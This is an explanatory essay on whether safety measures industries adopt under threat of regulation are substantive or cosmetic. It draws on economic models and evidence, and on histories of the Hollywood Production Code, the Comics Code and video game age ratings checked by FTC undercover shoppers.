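# Whether Safety Measures Built Under Threat of Regulation Are Substantive or Cosmetic

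## Why industries regulate themselves first, and how to tell whether it works

In March 1995 six of the biggest securities firms on Wall Street agreed to tighten their controls over how they sold and traded private derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. No law required them to, but the *Wall Street Journal* described the agreement as an effort to head off legal restrictions. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, cite that report along with a blunter remark from the technical director of the home appliance makers' association, who thought the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government".

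Preemptive self-regulation means rules that an industry adopts for itself to make a threatened law less likely or weaker. Film studios, comic-book publishers, video game makers, chemical companies, nuclear operators, stockbrokers, websites and social media platforms have all written such rules. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also written safety rules while legislatures decide what to require. The older industries offer better evidence on whether self-regulation works, because in most of them the threat has passed and researchers have had time to measure the results.

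Firms also regulate themselves for reasons other than heading off regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) mentions reassuring buyers about quality, satisfying employees and softening competition. So a pledge made in the same month as a bill may have other causes. The motive also doesn't determine what the pledge is worth, because a rule adopted for cynical reasons can still keep poison out of a river.

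### Whether a measure works and whether it lasts

People who argue about self-regulation often fail to separate whether a measure is substantive from whether it is durable. A measure is substantive if it reduces the harm more than whatever the firms would have done without it. It is cosmetic if it improves the industry's image without changing how the industry deals with the harm. A measure is durable if firms still apply it at its original strength after the threat that produced it has faded.

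Suppose a legislature is considering a bill on factory smoke, and four factory owners respond. The first rebuilds the furnaces, which cuts the smoke and keeps it down after the bill fails. That measure is substantive and durable. The second switches to cleaner, more expensive coal but goes back to the old coal once the legislators lose interest, so the measure is substantive but temporary. The third appoints an environmental committee that meets every quarter for thirty years and never changes what the factory emits, which makes it cosmetic but durable. The fourth buys newspaper advertisements about clean air and cancels them the week after the vote, a measure that is both cosmetic and temporary.

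The committee is probably the most likely to mislead an observer, because thirty years of meetings look like serious effort. The coal did give people cleaner air for a while, so dismissing it would be unfair, though easy.

### How much firms will volunteer

Maxwell and colleagues built a model of why firms give anything up before a law forces them to. Their case is pollution, though they say the logic carries over to other kinds of restraint. The model has three stages:

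1. Firms choose how far to cut pollution of their own accord, which may be not at all.
2. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to press for a law. Pressing is expensive. People have to find out what the pollution does to them, locate others who mind, agree on a demand and then pay for lobbying, while the firms lobby in the opposite direction. How strict a law comes out depends on what each side spends.
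3. The firms make and sell their goods under whatever limits now apply.

We can solve a game like this by reasoning backwards from the end. Before acting, firms can estimate how much citizens would gain from a campaign after paying for it. If voluntary cuts already give citizens that much, the campaign isn't worth starting.

Suppose a law would bring citizens 100 units of benefit and organising to get it would cost them 40. A campaign would then be worth 60 to them, so firms can remove the reason for it by volunteering 60 units of restraint, 40 fewer than the law would have imposed. If organising costs 90, the campaign is worth only 10, and firms need to offer only 10. If organising costs more than 100, citizens won't campaign even if firms offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call citizens in that position "blockaded".

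An industry therefore offers more when the threat of regulation is stronger. The harm from pollution affects the offer only through what citizens would gain from a law, so the same harm can lead to a generous pledge in one place and none in another.

The subtraction implies that firms will always volunteer, since 100 minus any cost is less than 100. In the full model, firms may not volunteer if organising is very cheap for citizens, who keep whatever the firms have already installed and can lobby for more. To prevent that lobbying, firms may have to offer more than the law would have required. They will go slightly beyond the law's level to avoid their own lobbying costs, but past a certain point they do better to volunteer nothing and fight the law. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that government subsidies for citizens' groups may encourage voluntary restraint up to a point, but that larger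 subsidies may end it.

*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014) describes the firms' stopping point differently. In its model, legislative gridlock protects the status quo, because there is a range of policies that no coalition of legislators can agree to change. A firm that faces only a threat of legislation restrains itself just enough to reach the edge of that range. Lobbying and self-restraint are substitutes, so when activists make an issue matter more to the voters of the pivotal legislators, lobbying becomes more expensive, and the firm lobbies less and restrains itself more. An activist campaign aimed directly at the firm can push it further than the threat of a law would.

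Both models have firms doing roughly the minimum. That makes it important to know what happens when the minimum falls.

### Why sunk spending outlasts a policy

The firms in the earlier example volunteered 60 when organising cost 40. A year later, the scandal has left the news, the campaign groups have lost members, and organising would cost 90. The firms would now need to offer only 10.

If the 60 took the form of rebuilt plant, little changes. The firms can't recover the money by tearing the equipment out, although they might save on running costs by switching some of it off. If the 60 was a company policy, the firms can cut it to 10 with a new memo, and nobody will find it worthwhile to organise against the memo. Such a policy is therefore likely to weaken, but not necessarily to disappear, because a threat worth 10 remains.

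Maxwell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the voluntary cuts in their model are binding. A firm might build the cuts into its production technology, sell an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it logs a forest, or use advertising to tie its public image to the cuts so firmly that it can't back out. They explain in an endnote that restraint that isn't binding has no value as a commitment and so no strategic effect.

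Read strictly, this means that a revocable promise should never persuade a well-informed public to stop pressing for regulation. People who do stop may not have looked that far ahead, or they may be relying on the threat that a legislature, regulator or court could still act if the voluntary measure fails. Maxwell and colleagues point to European "voluntary" agreements of this kind, which firms often sign with a government that has made clear it will regulate if the promised reductions don't appear. Such a threat can keep a revocable policy in place, but only as long as somebody would carry it out.

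### The test on toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues looked at American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992 to see whether firms respond to the threat of regulation. Releases fell by 40%, although no regulation limited them at the time. A 1986 law had required companies to report what they released, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. In the model's terms, this disclosure made it easier for citizens to organise, because they no longer had to find the facts themselves.

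The threat of regulation can't be observed directly, so the study used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents in each state as a stand-in. But heavy pollution might affect how many people join such groups, or where environmentally minded people choose to live. The study therefore first predicted membership from other facts about each state, such as education and voting, and then tested whether states with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped.

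Each additional conservation group member per thousand residents was associated with releases lower by about 5% of the average, where a typical state had a little over two members per thousand. The estimate is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it is small compared with the general trend. On average across the states, releases per dollar of goods fell by nearly twice that amount every year, though in Montana they did not fall at all. The method also relies on the strong assumption that education and voting affect pollution only through group membership. States with many conservationists also have environmentally minded customers and neighbours angry about pollution, as well as a greater chance of new laws, so the test can't show which of these led factories to cut releases.

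In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 Program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels, by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the request, but they may have taken the list as a sign of which chemicals the agency would target next. From 1991 to 1994, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42%, while releases of the other chemicals on the reporting list fell by 22%. The 20-point gap suggests that the programme had an effect, but it would also have appeared if the agency had happened to choose chemicals that were cheaper to cut.

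No figures exist from before 1987, so there is no way to tell whether disclosure itself started the decline. Together, the results fit the theory that threats produce real cuts, but they also fit a few other theories.

### When everyone might gain

The paper's boldest claim is that when firms preempt a law by regulating themselves, both they and citizens end up better off than under the law. Firms must benefit, because otherwise they would not have volunteered. The benefit to citizens is less obvious, because in the simple example they end up with 60 either way.

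Firms make their voluntary cuts first and can't undo them. If citizens then campaign, they start from a cleaner position, spend less on lobbying and end up with a higher total than they would have reached without the cuts. The firms' offer has to match that higher total, so citizens who accept it must be getting more than 60.

The argument holds only if the cuts are binding, citizens can see them, and lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Maxwell and colleagues also judge preemption against a modest standard, the law that real lobbying would have produced. In their model, that law is already weaker than the best one for society, because citizens are many and scattered while firms are few. Self-regulation can be even further from the best level and still count as a gain for everyone, since it saves both sides the cost of lobbying.

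This account leaves out time. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models the contest over time and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. If a harm builds up year by year, the delay could cancel out the saving. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, an article on how private rules affect voters, notes that the benefits depend on a genuine initiative and shrink if firms are only greenwashing, which means advertising environmental virtues they don't have.

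### Does voluntary action cool the demand for a law?

According to the theory, citizens look at what firms have done and decide that a law is no longer worth the trouble. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this experimentally on voters, activists and government officials, three groups who press for environmental rules.

In the study that Malhotra (2019) describes in a plain-language summary, people first said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary alternative. It was either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies in the industry or only half had signed up. Then they answered the question about the ban again.

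Voluntary programmes lowered support for the strict measure in all three groups, and how many companies joined mattered more than how deep the programme was. In political contests the researchers simulated from the answers, supporters of the law won 68% of the time when there was no self-regulation. That figure fell to 4% when every company joined a deep programme, and to 16% even when the programme was shallow. Programmes that covered only half the industry had much less effect. Malhotra infers that industry-wide greenwashing "may be effective".

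These percentages are shares of simulated contests, and a modest shift in opinion can change the outcome of many contests at once. The shift has also proved hard to reproduce in later work. Taken at face value, the result would be troubling, because a shallow pledge is easy to make and an industry association can collect signatures.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments on more than 2,800 Americans, using real company pledges. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance commitments.) Telling people about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no detectable effect on their support for bottle-deposit laws. For the second experiment they chose insecticides that harm bees, where a large effect was more likely because few people have firm views on the subject and Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest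 effect there. Reading about Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Two opposing reactions seemed to be involved. People thought the problem was already being fixed, which lowered their support, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which raised it.

Those experiments were about single companies, but Malhotra and colleagues had found their main effect when a whole industry signed up, so Kim and colleagues also repeated that version. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among people who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information.

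Swiss studies found similar results. In Kolcava (2022), *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, some of the 2,112 Swiss participants read about voluntary action by retailers or car importers, others read the same text followed by an article accusing the firms of greenwashing, and the rest read a neutral text. Reading about voluntary action alone did not measurably change support for regulation. The accusation lowered people's opinion of the firms' efforts by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale but barely changed their support for a law. Exposing a cosmetic pledge may therefore do little to increase public demand for regulation. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) is less directly relevant because it studied individuals' own good deeds. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers offered people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly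 fund, and the offer did not reduce their support for the law.

On ordinary voters, then, the sceptics have the better evidence. That doesn't refute the preemption model, which depends on whether anyone goes to the effort and expense of organising. People can favour a law for years without doing anything to get it passed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports a June 2026 poll in which American voters preferred required government review of the most capable AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Even with that much support, someone has to turn the preference into a statute, and the people who do so are mostly activists and officials. Kim and colleagues say that their studies don't show whether voluntary efforts win over regulators or redirect activist campaigns. Few studies have challenged or repeated the original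 finding for those two groups.

### Free riders, bad recruits and empty offices

An industry is a group of competitors, not the single actor described so far, and a joint programme gives each firm a chance to cheat the others.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that outsiders can seldom tell a clean firm from a dirty one. If they could, each firm would have its own reputation and a joint programme would be unnecessary. Because they can't, an accident at one plant hurts every company in the industry, while one company's good conduct helps them all. This shared reputation encourages free riding, because a firm can benefit from the programme's good name without bearing its cost. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied example.

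Free riding also reduces what firms will offer in the first place. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms acting separately can prevent a law in fewer circumstances than firms that agree on a common level of restraint, because at that level each firm would rather let the others pay. If the required offer is small enough, a firm may still pay its share because it realises that its refusal would bring on the law for everybody. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let rivals coordinate on pollution, though not on prices.

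Another problem is adverse selection, in which the worst performers join because they gain most from the label. A heavy polluter worried about lawsuits gains more than a clean firm does from a certificate showing that it follows the industry's accepted practices. Unless the programme screens applicants, its membership fills with companies that want the label for protection. Lenox adds that there may then be moral hazard, the economists' term for members making less effort because the label protects them whether or not they keep improving.

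Punishment would help with all of these problems, and some communities punish very effectively. Lenox cites New England lobster fishermen who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. A trade association can't do anything like that. Antitrust law stops its members from jointly boycotting a rival, fines may also draw the attention of antitrust authorities, and a company that dislikes its penalty can resign. The association can still expel a member, but that only hurts if membership is valuable.

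Even a sincere programme with the right members can fail inside the firm through decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy separate from daily practice. The company can then show the policy to outsiders and ignore it at work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations*, arguing that organisations adopt certain structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. When those structures get in the way of the work, the organisation loosens the connection between the two. A company might appoint a safety officer with a title and a budget, but never show the officer a decision while it can still be changed. This can happen without anyone planning to deceive, and the officer may be working very hard.

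### Measuring what a programme changed

The effect of a programme is difficult to estimate because whether a measure is substantive depends partly on what the firms would have done without it, and nobody can observe that. Researchers call what would have happened the counterfactual.

Comparing firms before and after they join is an obvious but poor substitute. Releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell by 42%, but releases of chemicals outside the programme fell by 22% over the same years. A company that credited the programme with the whole 42% would have included reductions caused by whatever was already making American factories cleaner.

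Researchers therefore compare members with non-members, so it again matters which firms join. For example, the average member of a programme might emit 120 tonnes a year when the programme begins and 96 five years later, while the average non-member goes from 80 to 64. Someone who looks only at the final year will conclude that the programme is a sham because members emit more. The trade association will say that its members cut an average of 24 tonnes and non-members only 16. But both groups cut their emissions by a fifth, which suggests that the programme had no effect.

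Even the proportional comparison can mislead. Dirty plants often have cheap improvements still to make, and Maxwell and colleagues found that the states with the highest release rates in 1987 had cut their releases the most by 1992. If dirty firms are the ones that join, their emissions may fall faster than other firms' for reasons unrelated to the programme.

Correcting for this requires modelling the decision to join. One way is to match each member with an outsider of similar size, line of business and past record, then compare how the two change. Matching can account only for recorded traits, so it can't correct for a manager who wanted to join and would have cleaned up anyway. Another way is to find a factor that makes firms more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect their pollution, and to use only the part of membership that this factor explains. Maxwell and colleagues treated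 conservation groups in much this way, and the doubts about education and voting in their study show how hard it is to find such a factor.

Non-members are also an imperfect comparison group because they face the same threatened law. Comparing them with members shows only what membership added, not what the threat achieved. If the threat leads every firm to cut by a fifth, members and non-members will look alike and the programme will appear worthless, even though the threat had a large effect.

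Whether a voluntary code "worked" also depends on what it is compared with, and people who argue about it are often using different baselines. In the worked example, firms volunteered 60 units where a law would have brought 100. That is a substantive measure compared with no action at all, but compared with the law that never passed, it is a loss of 40 units, minus whatever the campaign would have cost.

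The choice of what to count also matters. The number of companies that have signed a code, or the share with a written policy, is easy to collect but is weak evidence of success, because it includes companies whose policies are decoupled from what they do. Tonnes of pollution released, injuries, or the number of children sold a product meant for adults are better measures. A firm that reports on itself also has an interest in the result, a problem that verification by someone outside its control partly addresses. Kolcava, summarising research on environmental programmes, notes that the benefits of voluntary corporate action tend to stay modest without institutional oversight.

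To test whether a safety measure lasts, evaluators have to follow it after the threat of regulation fades. A study that ends while the bill is still pending can't distinguish a factory owner who rebuilt the furnaces from one who bought better coal. They need to identify when the threat faded, for example when the bill failed or the majority changed, and compare the measure's strength then with its strength some years later. Few evaluations run that long, so much of the evidence on what lasts comes from the histories of particular industries.

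## Film and comics: content codes adopted to avoid censorship

In 1921 legislators in 37 American states introduced almost a hundred bills to censor films. The studios had no constitutional defence, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that freedom of speech did not extend to the cinema. They also sold each film nationwide and dreaded having to cut it differently for Kansas and New York. In 1922 they formed a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it and repair Hollywood's reputation.

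Hays had no way to enforce his 1927 list of eleven subjects that studios should never show and twenty-six that they should treat carefully. In 1930 the association adopted a longer Production Code, drafted by a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, and a Catholic trade-paper editor, Martin Quigley. Under the Code, films could not make crime attractive, mock the clergy or show sexual relationships between black and white characters, and criminals had to be punished.

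### One code, with and without enforcement

The studios often ignored the Code for its first four years, but they began obeying it in July 1934, and most continued to do so well into the 1950s. The rules barely changed in 1934, so comparing the two periods is close to an experiment on the effect of enforcement.

Until 1932 the chief reviewer was Jason Joy, who had a small staff to review about 500 films a year. Joy couldn't order a studio to cut anything, so he reasoned with producers and sometimes pleaded. From 1931 studios had to submit their scripts, according to Ilian Film's *The Motion Picture Production Code*, but a producer who disliked a decision could appeal to the "Hollywood Jury", a committee of producers whose own films would also come up for review. The Depression had also left studios desperate for income, and racy or violent films sold tickets. Joy won some cuts, and later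 took a job at Fox, whose films he had been reviewing.

Pressure on the studios rose sharply in 1933 and 1934. Catholic leaders organised a boycott of "indecent" films, and members of a new Legion of Decency pledged not to watch them. The country had about twenty million Catholics, so the boycott threatened the studios' income. An article in Reason calls the 1930 Code "toothless" and describes federal censorship as a real prospect by 1934.

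In June 1934 the association set up a new review office, the Production Code Administration, under Joseph Breen, a Catholic with a background in public relations. No script could go into production without Breen's consent, and every finished film needed the office's seal, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Appeals now went to the association's board instead of the producers' jury. Today in Civil Liberties History reports that the major cinema chains, which Hollywood studios largely owned, also agreed not to show any film without a seal.

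The agreement with the cinemas probably mattered most. A studio could still shoot whatever it liked, but it would have had few profitable places to show a film that broke the code. The chains were gatekeepers, meaning parties that can make a voluntary rule expensive to break by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks it.

The code changed the content of films. Breen's office had brief nude scenes cut from the master negative of *Tarzan and His Mate* in 1934. Because the hero of Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* murders his first wife and gets away with it, Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film made her death an accident.

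Some historians think this contrast is too simple. Maltby (2003), in *More Sinned Against than Sinning*, questions the usual picture of a lawless "pre-Code" Hollywood, and his chapter *The Production Code and the Hays Office* treats the account of a code forgotten until 1934 as the industry's official story. That story of sin and reform suited an industry that wanted credit for reforming. According to University of Missouri–St. Louis course notes on the chapter, Maltby also argues that the big studios cared far more about controlling the market than about film content, and could make concessions on content at less economic risk.

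The boycott, the threatened law, the new reviewer and the cinemas' agreement also arrived within about a year, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The Code's decline gives some further evidence, because the pressures and arrangements that sustained it did not all end at the same time.

### After the studios lost their cinemas

The panic of 1934 passed, but Breen enforced the Code rigidly until he left in 1954. The studios still owned the cinemas for most of that time, and states could still censor films.

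In 1948 the Supreme Court's antitrust decision in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* led the big studios to sell their cinemas. The new owners could book a film without a seal if they thought it would draw a crowd. In 1952 the Court reversed its 1915 position and gave films free-speech protection, which made state censorship much harder to defend and removed most of the legal threat to the industry. In 1953 the director Otto Preminger released a comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, without a seal, and it still did well.

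The court rulings were only part of the reason the Code weakened, because competition from television and foreign films also led American studios towards bolder material. Most studios followed the Code for several more years, perhaps out of habit or caution, and the association did not replace it until 1968, after a period of minimal enforcement.

### Age ratings and what they permit

The association's president, Jack Valenti, introduced age ratings as the replacement in November 1968. Ratings restrict who may see a film and leave studios free to decide what goes into it. A board of parents employed by the industry's own rating office watches each film and chooses its rating. Today G means all ages may attend, PG means parental guidance is advised, PG-13 (added in 1984) is a warning to parents of children under 13, and R means anyone under 17 must come with a parent or guardian.

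No law requires cinemas to apply these labels. Cinema owners helped set up the system, which gives them an answer for angry parents and local officials. They also had reason to fear a law, since in April 1968 the Supreme Court had upheld a New York ban on selling minors sexual material that adults could lawfully buy. BFI's *Pre-Code* describes the 1968 ratings as one of a series of measures, beginning in 1922, that film leaders took because they feared legislation. Undercover shoppers have tested whether cashiers enforce the ratings by turning away underage customers, for both films and games.

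The board may become more lenient while its labels stay the same. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health looked for this "ratings creep" in 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003. They compared each film's official rating with descriptions of its content from two independent review services. The Harvard Crimson reports that violence and sex increased in PG films; violence, sex and profanity in PG-13 films; and sex and profanity in R films. Thompson told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that films contained "significantly more" violence, sex and profanity than films with the same rating a decade earlier.

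Valenti called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards do not change. If a rating is meant to tell parents what most parents at the time would think of a film, a board that adjusts its standards as opinion changes is doing its job. But a parent who remembers what PG meant in 1992 will misjudge a PG film in 2003, and a child who sees everything rated PG will see more violence. If ratings are meant to stay consistent and limit the violence children see, the measure has weakened, even though every cinema still displays the label.

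National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* disputed press reports that a PG-rated comedy was milder than its G-rated sequel, pointing out that the original had riskier jokes and a plot about divorce. That objection concerns one pair of films and does not affect the average across 1,906 films. A comparison of 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006 found a clear rise in violence but no similar rise in other adult content. The evidence for drift is therefore stronger for violence than for sex and swearing.

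Evidence that the drift has harmed anyone is weaker still. *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas*, a study of firearm killings, describes as a hypothesis the idea that screen violence makes guns seem normal to young people. The comic-book industry had the same problem much earlier, when it wrote a strict code against a harm that nobody had demonstrated.

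### The comics industry's two codes

American comic-book publishers tried self-regulation twice. In 1948, as towns passed ordinances against crime and horror comics, some publishers formed an association and adopted a six-point code and a seal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) records that only 12 publishers joined, together producing about a third of all comic books. Dell, the market leader, stayed out. Its vice president, Helen Meyer, told senators that publishers of crime comics would have used Dell "as an umbrella", which is the free riding that Lenox describes.

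Members soon began to resign, some because they didn't want to be associated with the other publishers and others because they wouldn't meet the standards. By 1950 the association could no longer afford to review anything, but the remaining members kept printing its seal, which was now purely cosmetic. Senators later found the seal on crime and horror comics.

The comics industry's second attempt at self-regulation followed a much bigger scare. In the spring of 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile crime, and a Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings in New York. William Gaines, whose company EC Comics specialised in horror, did not help the industry's case when he defended a cover showing a woman's severed head as in good taste for a horror comic. The subcommittee rejected government censorship, but warned that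 if self-regulation failed again, "other ways and means" would be found.

In October 1954 a new association adopted the Comics Code. Its 41 provisions banned vampires and werewolves, barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, and required good to triumph in every story. Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, led five reviewers who inspected the artwork before printing and later checked the published issues against the pages they had approved. By late December they had rejected 126 stories and replaced 5,656 drawings, according to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (Mitchell, 2013).

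Comics reached newsstands through 13 national distributors and well over a thousand local wholesalers, and the Senate report had identified the distributors as a key point of control. The association's president said that its member distributors would not block comics without the seal, because doing so might be illegal. In practice, as the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg explains, wholesalers handled only comics with the seal, apart from Dell's and the *Classics Illustrated* series.

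Gaines had refused to join and couldn't get his comics distributed. He gave in at the end of 1954, but his comics sold badly even with the seal. After months of quarrels with Murphy, he resigned in October 1955 and gave up comic books for *Mad*, which did not need approval because it was a magazine.

Several other publishers closed in the same decade. Nyberg attributes this partly to the code, but also to distribution problems and the loss of readers to television. Mitchell cites trade estimates that monthly sales fell from a peak of 90 million copies in 1953 to 40 million by the end of 1955. But sales had begun to fall before the code existed, and no reliable industry-wide circulation figures survive.

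The comics code came too late to prevent state laws. By July 1955 about a dozen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or allowed their sale only to adults. New York wrote parts of the code into its statute, over the association's protests. Congress passed no such law, but the code may not be the reason, since the subcommittee had been reluctant to censor comics from the start.

The code lasted for decades after the scare. As the controversy died down, publishers made the seal less prominent on their covers, but the reviewers kept enforcing the rules. In 1971 the association allowed horror comics again and relaxed the rules on crime. Around that time Marvel published a *Spider-Man* story about drug abuse without approval, but promised to submit all its later comics for review.

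A new way of selling comics eventually undid the code. From the 1970s, specialist distributors supplied comic shops directly, and those shops would stock comics without a seal. Publishers who wanted adult readers could now bypass the wholesalers, and even members of the association set up separate lines that skipped review. Marvel left in 2001, and DC and Archie dropped the seal in 2011. The wholesalers' refusal to carry comics without a seal had kept the code in force long after the Senate lost interest, much as the studios' cinemas had helped Breen enforce the film code.

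### Satisfying critics and reducing harm

The Comics Code was better enforced and lasted longer than most voluntary measures, but it is much harder to tell whether it reduced any harm. The Senate had held its hearings in New York over juvenile delinquency, and the evidence linking delinquency to comics was poor even at the time. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) notes that most experts disagreed with Wertham. Murphy himself said that in nine years as a magistrate he had never known anyone connected with a case to blame a youngster's misdeeds on comics.

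Wertham's evidence later proved worse than it had looked. When his papers became widely available in 2010, the library scholar Carol Tilley compared the case notes with his book. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), she found that he had altered children's ages and words and left out other likely causes of their behaviour. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives examples. Wertham split the remarks of fifteen-year-old Carlisle among what appear to be five different boys, and omitted Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a thirteen-year-old he had never met, without mentioning her reading disability or her gang.

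Tilley's finding removes evidence that comics did harm, but it does not show that they were harmless. In 1949 the sociologist Frederic Thrasher had concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence either way on whether comics affected delinquency. *The Eye Is The Window for the Soul*, a dissertation on the campaign against comics, argues that concentrating on Wertham and the hearings obscures other critics who had different objections.

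Those other objections support the view that the code was substantive. Many parents didn't want a seven-year-old looking at severed heads, whether or not it led to crime. The Senate report also argued that publishers should remove whatever might harm children without waiting for research to settle the matter. If the harm is children's exposure to gore, Murphy's reviewers clearly reduced it. A committee in Cincinnati that rated comics every year found 57% of them free of objectionable content in 1956, up from 37% the year before.

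In the same ratings, the committee objected to 105 of the 203 comics that carried the seal, but to only 10 of the 65 that didn't. This is probably due more to which publishers joined than to what the code achieved, since Dell had never published crime or horror and didn't use the seal. Still, a parent who relied on the seal would have been more likely to choose a comic the committee objected to than one who avoided it.

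The stronger argument against the comics code is based on what it prohibited. Reviewers removed slang, and publishers could not show policemen or judges in a way that encouraged disrespect for authority. Murphy said that a quarter of the altered drawings had needed less emphasis on "feminine curves". It is difficult to see how any of this would have prevented juvenile delinquency. The rules also put some people out of business, and Nyberg argues that they reinforced the idea that comics were only for children. The film code had a more serious version of the same weakness, since its ban on depicting interracial relationships protected nobody, although it pleased some censors.

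On balance, the Comics Code substantively limited what children could buy, but nobody has shown that it reduced delinquency. It changed thousands of pages, whereas the 1948 seal was cosmetic. Mitchell reports that David Finn, whose public relations firm had advised the earlier association, thought publishers had got themselves out of trouble without ever facing the social questions their business raised.

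Maxwell and colleagues' preemption model helps explain how this can happen, because what firms offer depends on what campaigners want. If campaigners have misidentified the cause of a harm, an industry can adopt every rule they ask for and enforce it strictly for half a century without reducing the harm.

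## Video games: age ratings tested by undercover shoppers

The fighting game *Mortal Kombat* reached American home consoles in September 1993, with finishing moves gory enough to alarm parents. Nintendo made the publisher turn the blood into grey sweat. Its rival Sega kept the blood, which players could unlock with a widely published code, and labelled the game suitable for 13-year-olds under its own rating system. Sega's version outsold Nintendo's five to one.

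That December, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent games. Hours before it opened, the industry announced it would create a common rating system. Kohl told the companies that Congress would act if they didn't. In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to set up a federal rating commission of five presidential appointees. He said he meant it to push the companies into acting and would drop it if they did. At a second hearing in March, Walmart, Toys "R" Us and the games chain Babbage's agreed to stock only rated games. The industry presented its Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) to Congress in July, and the board began work in September.

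This bargain covered only labels. The retailers had not decided whether to refuse adult games to children, and nobody had promised to make games less violent. Once the labels existed, Nintendo allowed *Mortal Kombat II* onto its console uncut. Lieberman complained in 1997 that ratings had not stopped companies from making very violent games. Like film ratings, the system could protect children only if somebody used the labels to keep certain games from them.

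### How a game gets its rating

According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language and gambling, and sends a video showing typical play and the most extreme content. At least three trained raters, who are not allowed to have ties to the industry, watch the video and recommend a rating. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and submit it again.

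Raters don't play a game before rating it, so the initial rating depends heavily on the publisher's honesty. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a game can take more than 50 hours to play, and that players' choices can lead to very different scenes. Staff test many games after release, usually spending four or five hours on a retail game, according to an employee in ESRB's *A Conversation with Bill and Rocco*.

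The main age categories on the label are E for everyone, E10+ for ages 10 and up, T for teenagers, M for 17 and over, and AO for adults only. Short descriptors such as "Blood and Gore" give the reasons for the rating, and further notices cover features such as in-game purchases. If the publisher of a boxed game conceals something relevant, the ESRB can correct the rating and fine the publisher up to $1 million.

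No federal law requires a game to have a rating, but every console maker does, and so do some large retailers. A publisher that skipped the process would lose console sales, much as a comic without a seal once lost newsstand sales. But these requirements don't stop a shop from selling an M-rated game to a 13-year-old.

### Sending children to the shops

After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began testing whether shops enforced the ratings. A contractor sent children aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to try to buy M-rated games, tickets to R-rated films, R-rated DVDs and CDs with a warning about explicit lyrics. The number of visits to each chain reflected its market share (FTC, 2011).

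The table gives the percentage of children who succeeded, combining the series in FTC (2009) with the two later surveys.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Explicit CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | – | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | – | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2005–06 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
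| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

Six years after the ESRB opened, its M label did very little to stop children from buying the games that carried it. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, says in its *FTC Survey* that the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the first undercover shopping results. By 2012, game sellers were turning away 87% of the children sent to test them.

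Part of the fall may reflect a change in where the children shopped. In the 2005 survey, according to FTC figures, national sellers sold M-rated games to 35% of the children who tried to buy them, and regional or local sellers to 63%. In 2010–11, all 278 attempts took place at six national chains. The rate for national chains alone fell from 35% to 13%, a large drop but smaller than the one in the table.

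By 2009, all eight large video game retailers that the FTC contacted had a policy against selling M-rated games to children under 17, and seven had registers that prompted cashiers to ask for photo identification. Most also belonged to the ESRB's retail council, whose members agree to two undercover audits a year, according to the ESRB.

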